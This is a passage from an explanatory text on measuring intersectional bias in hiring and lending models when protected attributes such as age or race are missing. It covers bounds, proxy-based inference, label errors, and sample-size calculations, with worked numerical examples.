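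Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap between groups is then unidentified unless the proxies perfectly predict either the protected attribute or the outcomes. Among people with the same proxy value, a two-valued attribute and a two-valued decision can combine in four ways. The datasets give the totals for each attribute value and each decision, which leaves one of the four probabilities free to vary.

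The calculation has three steps when the protected attribute has two values:

1. For each proxy value, find the limits on the share of people who are both older and rejected. It can't exceed the share who are older or the share who are rejected. It also can't be less than the sum of those two shares minus 100%, or less than zero. For senior jobs, where 90% are older and 30% are rejected, the limits are 20% and 30%.
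2. Average the lower limits over all proxy values, weighting each by how common it is, and do the same for the upper limits. Dividing the results by the overall share of older people gives the bounds on their rejection rate.
3. Repeat this for younger people. The largest possible age gap is the older group's highest rate minus the younger group's lowest, and the smallest is the reverse.

The limits in step 1 are the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities. Kallus and colleagues prove that the bounds from step 3 are sharp, meaning that the gaps consistent with the data are exactly those between the bounds.

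Error rates are harder to bound than selection rates because the dataset with the protected attribute usually doesn't show who was qualified. Suppose group B had 1,000 applicants, 400 of them qualified, and the employer knew only that 25% of all 1,000 were older. The 250 older applicants could include all 72 of the wrongly rejected people and no other qualified person, so the rejection rate for qualified older applicants would be 100%. They could also include none of the 72, for a rate of 0%. The earlier upper limit of 72% held only because the outside statistics described qualified applicants.

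Kallus and colleagues tested the method on two datasets in which race was recorded, so they could compare the bounds with the true gaps. For mortgages, the dataset with decisions contained 14,903 American applications, and county and income served as proxies for race. The bounds on differences in approval rates contained the true values but were too wide to rule out equal approval rates. Using income as well as county barely narrowed them.

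Their other test used 4,891 patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They fitted an algorithm that recommends a high or low dose and compared its true positive rates across racial groups, using genetic variants and current medications as proxies for race. The genetic variants were strongly associated with both race and the correct dose, and they were enough to show that the algorithm was less likely to identify the need for a high dose in Asian patients than in other patients. Even with both kinds of proxy, the data didn't show whether the true positive rate was lower for Black patients or for white patients.

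The two results differed because of the proxies, not the amount of data. The mortgage study had more records, but county and income were poor predictors of both an applicant's race and the lender's decision. An analyst can check how well the proxies predict each of these before calculating bounds, because each relationship can be measured within a single dataset.

A single estimate requires a further assumption, for example that the decision is unrelated to the protected attribute among people with the same proxy value. Under that assumption, 28.4% of older people in group B are rejected in the job example. Kallus and colleagues consider the assumption too unrealistic for most practical uses, since a few proxies are unlikely to capture every link between a decision and race.

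### Listing every possibility

*Beyond Internal Data* uses a simpler procedure, which generates many of the possible populations and calculates the fairness metric in each. In the job example, between 0 and 10 of the people rejected for trainee jobs and between 20 and 30 of those rejected for senior jobs were older. Each range contains 11 whole numbers, so there are 121 combinations. The analyst could calculate the older cell's rate for each combination and report the lowest, highest and average.

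In the paper's example, a bank's model approves loans based on savings and occupation. The bank's records contain those two variables, and census data contain occupation and ethnicity. If each variable has two values, a population is described by eight probabilities, and the two tables leave two of them free to vary. The researchers try 100 values for each of these two, which produces up to 10,000 possible populations. They apply the bank's model to each population and calculate the gap in approval rates.

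They tested the procedure on 25,000 simulated scenarios, made from 1,000 random populations and models with 25 pairs of tables for each. In 24 of the 25 pairs, the two tables disagreed to some degree about the variable they shared, as real data from different sources often do. The results were:

| | Difference in approval rates | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds that contained the true value | 100% | 100% |
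| Average width of the bounds | 0.569 | 1.828 |
| Average error when using the mean of the possible values | −0.002 | −0.010 |
| Standard deviation of that error | 0.151 | 0.410 |

Perfect coverage is guaranteed when the two tables agree, because the true population is then one of the possibilities by construction. Only the scenarios with conflicting tables test whether the bounds can fail. The average width of 57 percentage points is too large for most audits, since bounds that wide will often include both a serious disadvantage and a serious advantage for the same group.

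The mean of the possible values can be a poor estimate in a single audit, even though its average error was near zero. For the difference in approval rates, the errors had a standard deviation of 15 points and cancelled out only across thousands of randomly generated scenarios. Using the mean in a single audit also requires treating every generated population as equally likely, which is another untested assumption.

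The bounds can still be informative. The researchers applied the procedure to the Adult dataset, which contains census records on income, after reducing it to three binary variables. Every possible ratio of selection rates between the sexes was below 0.8, the threshold in the American 80% rule. An auditor could have concluded this without a file linking sex to the model's predictions.

The main limitation is computational. The experiments with this procedure cover only three two-valued variables, and the number of probabilities doubles with each added variable. If the bank wanted to cross ethnicity with age, the tables would leave six probabilities free instead of two. Trying 100 values for each would require testing up to a trillion combinations. The optimisation methods that Kallus and colleagues use for protected attributes with several values avoid this by searching directly for the extremes.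 The simulations also cover only approval rates, so they don't show how well the procedure works for false negative rates.

### From single-attribute gaps to gaps between cells

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, show when reliable gaps for each attribute can be used to calculate how large the gaps between intersectional subgroups could be. They measure unfairness as the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' probabilities of receiving the same prediction, as in differential fairness.

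Their exact result requires two conditions. The attributes must be independent in the population, so that each ethnic group has the same age distribution. They must also be independent among people who receive the same prediction. Together, these conditions imply that:

P(selected | older, B) = P(selected | older) × P(selected | B) / P(selected)

The effects of age and ethnicity then multiply. If younger people are 1.5 times as likely to be selected as older people, and people in group A are 1.4 times as likely as people in group B, younger people in group A are 2.1 times as likely to be selected as older people in group B. So the result holds only when age and ethnicity do not interact on the multiplicative scale.

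Independence in the population is not enough. In the gerrymandering example from Kearns and colleagues, race and sex are independent in the population, but a selected person's sex can be inferred from their race, so the single-attribute gaps don't indicate the gaps between cells.

When the conditions don't hold exactly, Molina and Loiseau add a margin that grows with the dependence between attributes. For each combination of attributes, they compare how common it is with how common it would be if the attributes were independent. They take the logarithm of this ratio and calculate its standard deviation, once for the whole population and once among people with the same prediction. A formula combines the two standard deviations into a single number, s*, which is zero only if both conditions hold. The margin added to the logarithm of the ratio is:

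2√2 × s* / √δ

Here δ is the share of comparisons for which the bound may fail. Each comparison is between two people drawn at random from those who received the same prediction. If δ is 10% and s* is 0.1, the margin is about 0.89, which multiplies the largest possible ratio by about 2.4.

This allowance matters for small cells because a cell that makes up 5% of the people with each prediction appears in slightly under 10% of these comparisons. With δ at 10%, the bound could therefore hold even if every comparison involving that cell exceeded it.

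The method also doesn't solve the employer's problem. Outside statistics might show how age and ethnicity are related in the population, but s* also depends on how they are related among people with the same prediction. Calculating that requires both labels for people the model assessed, and nobody in group B has an age label. The overall age gap, which the method also needs, is unidentified for the same reason. The method instead helps with cells that are labelled but very small, because the relationships between attributes are easier to estimate than each cell's rate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) accordingly discusses these bounds alongside other methods for sparsely represented subgroups.

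Even for that purpose, the bounds are loose. Molina and Loiseau tested them on 1990 US census data, using sets of eight protected attributes and a model that predicted poverty. They concluded that the bounds were "not very effective" and were mainly useful for explaining how the two kinds of unfairness are related. The sum of the single-attribute figures, with no margin added, was reasonably close to the true value on average. On randomly generated data, the same sum was close to zero even though the cells differed, because the differences averaged out within each attribute.

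### Sampling error and errors in the records

All the bounds so far treat group B's 18% rejection rate as exact, but it is an estimate from 400 people, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14.2% to 21.8%. When older people make up 25% of the group, the upper limit for the older cell is four times the group's rate, so its uncertainty is also four times as large. At a group rate of 21.8%, the limit rises from 72% to 87%.

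Kallus and colleagues use the same principle to build a confidence interval around their bounds, moving the lower limit down and the upper limit up to allow for sampling error. In large samples, the interval covers the whole range of possible values at least 95% of the time. When the analyst uses machine learning to estimate how the proxies relate to race and to decisions, errors in those estimates could distort the result, so the researchers add correction terms and apply each model only to data it was not trained on.

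More data would remove only part of the uncertainty. With 4,000 people in group B and the same rejection rate, the upper limit after allowing for sampling error would be 77%, and with unlimited data it would still be 72%.

The outside share may have its own sampling error. If the 25% came from a survey of 200 qualified applicants in group B, its confidence interval would run from 19% to 31%. A share of 19% would raise the older cell's upper limit to 95%, even if the 18% rejection rate were exact.

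Sampling error also weakens the conclusion that the worst cell is in group B, which needed no outside information. Group B's rate is only 2 points higher than the rate for older people in group A, and a 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −3 to +7 points. The conclusion is certainly true of these 2,000 applicants, but it may not be true of future applicants.

A confidence interval can be misleading when the estimate relies on an assumption. If the analyst assumes that group A's 6-point gap applies to group B, the estimated rate for group B's older cell is 22.5%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 27%. This looks like a measurement from a fairly large sample, although no one's age in group B is known. The interval accounts for chance variation in the recorded rates but not for the possibility that the assumption is wrong.

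Errors in the recorded outcomes can also make the bounds wrong. If the human assessors undervalued older people in group B, some qualified people whom the model rejected are missing from the 72. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 standard fairness datasets for three such problems: outcome labels that poorly represent what they are meant to measure, outcomes known only for selected people, and other organisational policies that influence the outcome. Every dataset had at least one problem, and about 60% had all three. They found that realistic amounts of error could make the bounds on many fairness metrics too wide to be informative, even when the protected attribute is recorded. Comparisons of selection rates were the least affected, because they don't depend on knowing the true outcome.

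## Inferring the missing labels

When the bounds are too wide to be useful, an analyst can predict the missing labels instead. In the invented hiring example, the employer might estimate the ages of group B's applicants from photographs, first names or graduation dates. Predicted ages give a single rejection rate for each cell. However, errors in the predictions distort those rates, and the employer has no true ages in group B to check the predictions against.

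### How label errors change a gap

Suppose the model really rejects 16.5% of the 300 younger people in group B and 22.5% of the 100 older ones, though the employer doesn't know this. The age gap is 6 points, as in group A, so there is no interaction on the additive scale. The employer uses a predictor that finds 80% of older people and correctly classifies 90% of younger ones:

| Predicted label | Really older | Really younger | Total | Rejection rate |
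|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 | 30 | 110 | 20.9% |
| Younger | 20 | 270 | 290 | 16.9% |

The measured gap is about 4.0 points, because each predicted group contains some people who belong in the other. With a worse predictor, which finds 60% of older people and correctly classifies 80% of younger ones, the gap shrinks to about 2.1 points. The general formula is:

measured gap = true gap × (share of "older" labels that are right + share of "younger" labels that are right − 1)

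For the better predictor, these shares are 73% and 93%, so the measured gap is 66% of the true one.

The predictor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this shrinkage. The worse predictor is correct for 75% of group B, but a predictor that labels everyone younger is equally accurate and leaves no older group to compare. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2023) describes a finding by Awasthi and colleagues that the most accurate attribute predictor does not necessarily give the most accurate estimate of bias.

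Shrinkage can also create a false interaction. If the employer uses true ages in group A and predicted ages in group B, the gap is 6 points in group A and 4.0 in group B. Older people in group B then appear to do 2 points better than age and ethnicity separately predict. With the worse predictor, the false interaction is −3.9 points. Using predicted ages in both groups would remove this error in the example only if the predictor were equally accurate in both.

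All these figures assume that the predictor's errors are unrelated to the hiring model's errors. The older people it misses must have the same rejection rate as the older people it finds, and the same must hold for younger people it labels correctly and incorrectly. The next table drops that assumption while keeping the true rates at 16.5% and 22.5% and the predictor's accuracy at 80% and 90%:

| | Older, labelled older | Older, labelled younger | Younger, labelled older | Younger, labelled younger | Measured gap |
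|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated | 22.5% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 4.0 points |
| Both rely on graduation dates | 27% | 4.5% | 30% | 15% | 13.5 points |
| Missing dates affect both | 17.5% | 42.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% | −1.1 points |

If the predictor and the hiring model both respond to early graduation dates, an applicant with such a date is more likely to be labelled "older" and to be rejected. The measured gap is then more than twice the true one. In the last row, the predictor labels people "younger" when their CVs contain no dates, and the hiring model penalises older applicants for the same omission, so the measured gap has the wrong sign. It is therefore unsafe to assume, as is common, that label errors only make a disparity look smaller.

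### Surname and address methods

The best-known method of this kind, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), infers people's race or ethnicity from census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Regulators have used it because American credit card and car loan companies must show that they don't discriminate by race, but generally can't require applicants to state their race.

Suppose 20% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3% of all group B members and 1% of all group A members. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.006 for group B and 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008 for group A. The applicant's probability of belonging to group B is therefore 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.008), or 43%.

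The multiplication assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same ethnicity, and that the census figures describe the people who apply. Even if both assumptions hold and every probability is correct, the resulting disparity estimate can be wrong.

BISG had supported a $98 million fine against a car loan company, and critics had found that it tended to exaggerate disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains why. The usual procedure gave each person the likeliest race and sometimes left out people whose probability for that race fell below a cutoff.

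The researchers imagine two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The high-income one has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the low-income one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. If everyone is assigned the most likely group for their neighbourhood, the measured gap is 100 points. Because address predicts both race and approval, this method counts the 30 approved disadvantaged people as advantaged and the 30 rejected advantaged people as disadvantaged.

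Chen and colleagues propose weighting by probability instead. A person in the high-income neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a member of the advantaged group and 0.3 of a member of the disadvantaged group. The table applies both methods to this policy, to another of their examples, and to a version of that example with the two groups' approval rates swapped:

| Lender's policy | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
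|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood alone decides | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Disadvantaged group does 10 points better than its neighbours | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Advantaged group does 10 points better than its neighbours | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

Weighting gives the right answer when people with the same proxy value have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Otherwise, the error in a group's estimated rate is:

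error = −(average covariance of group membership and outcome among people with the same proxy value) / (group's share of the population)

In the last row, the covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021 in each neighbourhood, and each group is half the population. The weighted estimate is therefore 4.2 points too low for the advantaged group and 4.2 points too high for the disadvantaged group. Weighting understates the disparity when a lender treats neighbours of different races unequally, which is the kind of discrimination an auditor most wants to find.

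The researchers tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which race was recorded. They used only the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as a proxy for race. Assigning the most likely race overstated the disparities between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and left 63% of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5%. The error was smaller at the low cutoff because two opposing biases partly cancelled out, so an analyst can't count on this elsewhere.

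Weighting can make the estimate less accurate. In the hiring example with unrelated errors, 73% of people labelled older and 7% of those labelled younger really are older. If the employer uses these figures as weights, the measured gap falls from 4.0 to 2.8 points, further from the true 6. Dividing the 4.0 points by 0.66 instead recovers the true gap. But for the lender who decides by neighbourhood, the same correction would turn the 100-point gap into an impossible 250 points.

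The two corrections rest on different assumptions. Dividing assumes that, within each true age group, correctly and incorrectly labelled people have the same rejection rate. Weighting assumes that older and younger people with the same predicted label or proxy value have the same rejection rate. The data usually can't show which assumption is more plausible, so the analyst has to judge. The bounds later developed for data that share only a proxy need neither assumption.

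Results about training fair models don't settle this choice either. Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, assigned random group labels to people whose predicted label was uncertain. When only 10% of the people in a set of face images had group labels, adding this step to a fair-training method produced fairer and more accurate models than using the same method on the labelled people alone. Kenfack and colleagues applied fairness constraints only to people whose predicted labels were fairly certain, and also report a better balance of fairness and accuracy. Both studies evaluate the trained model, and Kenfack and colleagues explicitly exclude the measurement of bias from their scope. In the mortgage data, excluding uncertain cases made the disparity estimate worse.

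### Carrying a predictor from one group to another

The condition for weighting holds automatically when an algorithm makes the decision and the proxies include all its inputs. Chen and colleagues note that people with the same proxy values then get the same decision. An employer that has the hiring model's inputs could therefore predict age from all of them, and the weighted rejection rates would be right if the predicted probabilities were right for qualified applicants in group B.

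The employer can't check this last condition. It can train a predictor on some of group A's 1,600 known ages and test it on the rest. Suppose the predictor correctly classifies 80% of older people and 90% of younger ones. Those rates were measured only in group A and may differ in group B. If 70% of group A's applicants with a certain kind of CV are older, the figure in group B could be 40% or 90%, and a larger sample from group A would not show which.

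Outside statistics allow a partial check. If 25% of group B's qualified applicants are older, a predictor with the same accuracy as in group A should label about 110 of the 400 "older". A very different number would be a warning. But the expected number doesn't show that the accuracy carried over, since other combinations also produce it. Each row below fits the same 110 and 290 labels, the same rejection rates and the same 25% share, and assumes that label errors are unrelated to rejection:

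| Older people found in group B | Younger people correctly classified in group B | True age gap implied | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 4.7 points | −1.3 points |
| 80% | 90% | 6.0 points | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | 14.0 points | +8.0 points |

If the employer corrects the gap using group A's accuracy, it gets the middle row and reports no interaction, but the bottom row fits the data equally well. The employer should therefore publish a table like this one instead of a single corrected figure, and say which accuracies it considers plausible in group B and why.

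The accuracy of inferred ages may vary between groups because the clues to age may differ. *Periocular Soft Biometrics* (2026), a survey of methods that use the area around the eyes, notes that people of the same age may look different depending on their sex and ethnicity. First names go in and out of fashion at different times in different communities. A graduation date may be a weaker clue for people who immigrated and retrained.

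Accuracy can also differ between groups when the clues work identically in both. According to *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026), a face-based estimator overestimated younger people's ages and underestimated older people's on every dataset tested. On one dataset, its average error was close to zero overall but ranged from 3.3 years too high for the youngest people to 4.8 years too low for the oldest. Suppose "older" means 50 or over. An estimator that guesses a few years too low will miss many people aged 51 but few aged 68. If group B's older applicants are mostly in their early fifties and group A's are mostly in their sixties, the estimator will identify a smaller share of group B's older applicants, even if it treats both groups' faces alike.

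### Evidence of unequal errors

The largest public tests of age estimation from faces come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, report results on about 11 million government photographs, and NIST continues to add algorithms. The evaluation uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. One test measures how often an algorithm judges a 17-year-old to be 25 or over. Some results for men in immigration office photographs, from the August 2025 update, were:

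| Algorithm | Born in Eastern Europe | Born in East Asia | Born in West Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Technical University 001 | 3% | 5% | 27% |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 6% | 36% | 84% |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 6% | 37% | 10% |
| Jumio 000 | 11% | 1.9% | 6% |

An analyst who tested the Czech algorithm only on Eastern European men would expect 3% of 17-year-olds to get such a wrong label, but the rate for West African men is nine times as high. The analyst could not apply a general correction either, because the region with the highest error rate varies by algorithm and can change between versions from the same developer. Neurotechnology's newer version made far fewer errors on West African men but no fewer on East Asian men.

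Error rates also depend on the combination of sex and region. The Czech algorithm judged 46% of 17-year-old East African women to be 25 or over, compared with 17% of East African men. One algorithm from the company Dermalog made the same error more often for Eastern European women (31%) than for East African women (13%).

These error rates concern teenagers, so an employer can't apply them to people over 50. Hanaoka and colleagues also chart average errors up to age 45, which show that the differences between groups continue into adulthood. At every age from 22 to 45, one CyberLink algorithm's age estimates were highest, relative to true age, for East African men and lowest for South Asian women. Region of birth is also only a rough substitute for ethnicity, though NIST considers it a strong indicator in many cases.

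Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic disparities are falling among the newest algorithms in NIST's May 2026 results. But Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that rankings still shift with demographics, image resolution and the weight given to each age. Better average performance makes a large error in group B less likely, but the employer would still have to assume the size of that error.

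Predictors of sex and ethnicity also make more errors on some groups than on others. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial gender classifiers made more errors on darker-skinned women. It also cites work on face recognition in which older African women were among the subgroups with larger error rates. Face recognition is a different task from predicting attributes, but this result suggests that a tool's errors can be concentrated in the subgroups that an intersectional analysis examines.

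In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested tools that infer race or gender from names, addresses or faces on North Carolina voter records and FairFace photographs. The tools tended to misclassify members of minorities as white, and the face-based tool tended to misclassify women as men. If a tool puts many minority applicants into the white group, the audited model's error rates for the two groups will look more alike than they are, unless the misclassified people have unusual outcomes.

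### Language models

Language models can infer several attributes at once without special training. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 information from 263 American profiles on the social network X. For each person, the model could choose one of six age bands, one of two genders and one of five racial or ethnic categories, or answer "unknown" where the evidence was too weak. For the condition with images they used an older model, GPT-4o:

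| Correct labels | Names only | Names, description and three posts | The same plus profile image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age band | 35% | 52% | 58% |
| Gender | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Race or ethnicity | 69% | 80% | 85% |
| All three | 23% | 41% | 49% |

The bottom row matters most for an intersectional analysis, since one wrong label puts a person in the wrong cell. Even with a photograph, crossing all three attributes would put about half of these people in the wrong cell or in none. Coarser age bands help. With three bands instead of six, and without the posts, all three labels were correct for 57% of them.

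The results may also be too favourable. Yang and colleagues chose people who had posted about their birthdays, and excluded profiles with ambiguous or inconsistent signs of age, gender or race. Annotators determined race mainly from selfies, and gender partly from first names and selfies. High scores for race and gender therefore partly measure how well the model reproduces the annotators' interpretation of the same clues. The age labels are better evidence because they came from the users' own birthday posts.

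Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and may do better. But the study could not have answered the employer's question even for GPT-5. It included only four Asian, five Black and five Hispanic users aged 65 or over, so an error rate for older members of any of these groups would be almost meaningless.

### Human annotators

An organisation can also pay people to judge age, sex or ethnicity from photographs. MIAP contains labels made this way. The estimated disparity is right only if the annotators' judgements match the true attribute, or if their errors are known in each group and unrelated to the model's errors. Annotators may judge age less accurately for an ethnic group they rarely meet, and again nobody can measure their accuracy in group B without true ages.

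Sony AI's *Exposing Limitations in Fairness Evaluations* (2023) compares manual and automated labels for 657 photographs from COCO, a standard image dataset. The two differed by more than 30% for age and gender and by up to 70% for skin tone. Sony AI concludes that automated labels are unreliable and recommends self-reported labels, manual labels or manual quality checks. At least one set of labels was often wrong, but without self-reported labels the comparison can't measure how much of the error came from the human annotators.

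Perceived labels are easier to justify when the concern is appearance itself. If a face analysis system works badly on people who look old, or interviewers reject them, how old they look matters more than their birth dates, and the analyst should report the gap by apparent age. The choice between real and apparent age can also affect the measured error of software. In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, the average error on one dataset was 4.75 years against people's real ages and 4.22 years against the ages that human observers gave them.

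### Multiple imputation

Statisticians often handle missing values with multiple imputation. The analyst builds a model of the missing attribute, fills in each gap with a random draw from the model's predictions, and repeats this to create several complete datasets. The final estimate is the average of the estimates from these datasets, and its standard error includes the variation between them. Unlike assigning each person the most likely label, this method avoids treating guesses as facts.

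For the result to be right, recorded data must explain why values are missing, and the model must correctly describe how the missing attribute relates to everything in the analysis, including the outcome. For group B the analyst has to borrow that relationship, so the choice of model largely determines the answer:

- If the model leaves out rejection and has no other useful variable, it gives rejected and accepted people the same chance of being older. The imputed age gap in group B is zero on average, and the interaction is −6 points.
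- If the model includes rejection, it learns from group A that 34.8% of rejected people and 23.7% of accepted people are older. Applied to group B, these shares give average rejection rates of 24.3% for older people and 15.8% for younger ones. The gap is 8.5 points and the interaction is +2.5.

Neither answer contains information about age and rejection in group B. The model with rejection gives group B the same odds ratio as group A, 1.71, just as the assumptions in the previous section copied group A's gap or its ratio of rates. The true interaction in this example is zero, so the +2.5 points come entirely from copying the odds ratio.

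Generating more imputed datasets would not account for the possibility that group B follows a different pattern. The spread between datasets reflects uncertainty about individual ages, given the model, and ordinary software cannot add this other uncertainty. An analyst can add it manually by imputing ages under several assumed relationships between age and rejection in group B and reporting how the result changes.

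### Objections to inferring people's identities

Some people leave their age or ethnicity blank because they fear discrimination. Predicting these attributes overrides that choice and can also misdescribe people. The categories are usually crude. Yang and colleagues, for example, removed gender-neutral profiles from their data, so their accuracy figures don't cover people who fit neither gender category. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their racial and gender categories are problematic, and used them because the inference tools offered no others. An organisation that builds a predictor for an audit could later use it to target or exclude people.

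Wrong labels can do direct harm when they influence decisions. Ghosh and colleagues fed inferred labels into an algorithm that LinkedIn developed to make rankings of job candidates more representative. Errors in the labels often left the rankings closer to the original unfair ones than to the best achievable. In some cases, the algorithm disadvantaged groups that the original rankings had not. They advise against using inferred labels in fair ranking unless the labels are extremely accurate.

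The usual reply is that an audit needs only totals. The auditor can weight people by probability without assigning anyone an identity, keep the results away from decision-makers and delete the individual predictions afterwards. Similarly, according to Chen and colleagues, American lending regulators may use inferred race to assess disparities, but nobody may use it to make lending decisions. Refusing to infer anything also carries a risk, because a disparity that nobody measures is likely to continue.

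This reply seems convincing where an organisation can't ask people directly and knows how accurate its predictions are in every group. It is much weaker for the employer, which would be guessing the ages of people in group B and couldn't measure the error in the resulting figure. Asking even some of them for their ages would respect their choice better and provide the evidence needed to check a predictor.

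## Calculating what each comparison could detect

If everyone in group B supplied an age, the employer could calculate the rejection rate in all four cells, but the cells might still contain too few people to tell a real disparity from chance. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size when it exists. An analyst can estimate power before collecting any labels, and so avoid asking people for personal information that could not show whether a disparity exists.

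### Standard errors and minimum detectable effects

The standard error of an estimate measures how much it would typically vary between samples of the same size. For the difference between two groups' rates it is:

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates, written as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. The model wrongly rejected 11.5% of 1,600 people in group A and 18% of 400 in group B, so the standard error of the ethnic gap is 2.1 points. Group B accounts for about 85% of the squared standard error because it is much smaller.

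By convention, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true gap of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because half of all samples would give a lower estimate. For an 80% chance of passing, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. This is the minimum detectable effect:

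minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error

The smallest reliably detectable difference is about 5.8 points for the ethnic gap and 5.7 points for the age gap in group A. The observed gaps, 6.5 and 6 points, are both significant. An observed ethnic gap of 4.1 points would also just have been significant, but the test would miss a true gap of that size about half the time, so a non-significant result would be a poor basis for declaring a model fair.

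In very large groups, a test against zero has the opposite weakness and flags gaps too small to matter. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) let the analyst test whether a gap exceeds a chosen tolerance instead. With a tolerance of 5 points, this test would reliably detect a true ethnic gap in the employer's data only if it were about 10.8 points or more. They add that organisations auditing their own models may prefer to reverse the test, so that they need significant evidence to conclude that the model is fair.

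### The interaction in the hiring example

An interaction combines four rates, so its squared standard error is the sum of four terms, one for each cell. The analyst has to assume rates for group B to calculate it. The table uses 16.5% for younger people and 22.5% for older people, the rates that would follow if group B had the same age gap as group A:

| Comparison | Ages known in group B | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
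|---|---|---|---|
| Group B against group A | None needed | 2.1 points | 5.8 points |
| Older against younger in group A | None needed | 2.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Older against younger in group B | All 400 | 4.7 points | 13.1 points |
| Interaction | All 400 | 5.1 points | 14.3 points |
| Interaction | 100 chosen at random | 9.6 points | 26.9 points |

Group B's overall rejection rate is fixed at 18%, so an interaction of 14 points would mean rates of about 33% for its older members and 13% for its younger ones. The model would have to reject older people in group B twice as often as older people in group A before the employer could expect to notice. With 100 ages labelled, the rate for older people in group B would have to be about 43%.

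The 100 older people in group B account for two thirds of the squared standard error, while all 1,600 people in group A account for less than a sixth. Testing the model on more people in group A would therefore barely lower the minimum detectable effect, which would still be 13 points even with unlimited data on that group. Spreading the same 2,000 people evenly over the four cells would lower it to about 9 points.

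Suppose the true interaction is 6 points, as large as group A's age gap. With all 400 ages, the employer would have about a 22% chance of detecting it. A positive estimate would have to be at least 10 points to be significant, so any significant positive estimate would overstate the interaction by at least two thirds. To have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction, the employer would need 5.7 times as many people in every cell, or about 11,400 qualified applicants in total.

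### Why interactions need larger samples

Andrew Gelman gives a general rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose N people are divided equally among four cells, and each person's outcome has variance σ², which is p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no outcome with rate p.

The age gap averaged over both ethnic groups compares two halves of the sample:

squared standard error = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

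The interaction uses four quarters:

squared standard error = 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the average gap. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction takes 4 times the sample needed to detect an average gap of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the average gap, detecting it takes 16 times the sample.

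A study with 80% power to detect the average gap has only about 10% power to detect an interaction half that size. If the interaction does reach significance, its estimate will be, on average, more than three times the true size.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. These are Gelman's three cases, restated as age gaps in two ethnic groups:

| Age gap in group A | Age gap in group B | Average gap | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average gap |
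|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 25 points | 20 points | 10 points | 16 times |
| 10 points | 30 points | 20 points | 20 points | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 points | 20 points | 40 points | The same |

In the bottom row, age matters only in group B. An analyst who suspects that a model harms only one cell therefore doesn't face the full penalty. Gelman treats the top row as a sensible default in psychology and medicine, where effects usually differ only moderately between groups. It is also a cautious default for fairness audits, because differences between intersectional subgroups in health research have been mostly additive.

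The comparison also changes if the analyst starts from the age gap within one group, as the employer does with group A. That gap uses only half of the sample, so with equal cells, detecting an interaction of the same size takes twice the total sample needed to detect the gap, not four times.

Gelman advises researchers to stop expecting statistical significance for interactions and to accept the uncertainty. He doesn't conclude that researchers should ignore interactions or assume they are zero. Following his advice, the employer would publish the estimated interaction with a confidence interval about 20 points wide, even after collecting every age.

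### More attributes, smaller cells

The number of cells multiplies with each added attribute. Suppose an employer has 2,000 qualified applicants, spread evenly, and the model rejects about 15% of them:

| Attributes crossed | Cells | People per cell | Minimum detectable difference between two cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2 categories) | 2 | 1,000 | 4.5 points |
| Sex and ethnicity (5) | 10 | 200 | 10 points |
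| Sex, ethnicity and age band (4) | 40 | 50 | 20 points |
| Sex, ethnicity, age band and disability (2) | 80 | 25 | 28 points |

Real cells are rarely equal in size, so comparisons that involve the smaller ones will be less sensitive than shown here. The figures in the bottom rows are also approximate, because the formula is unreliable for small samples.

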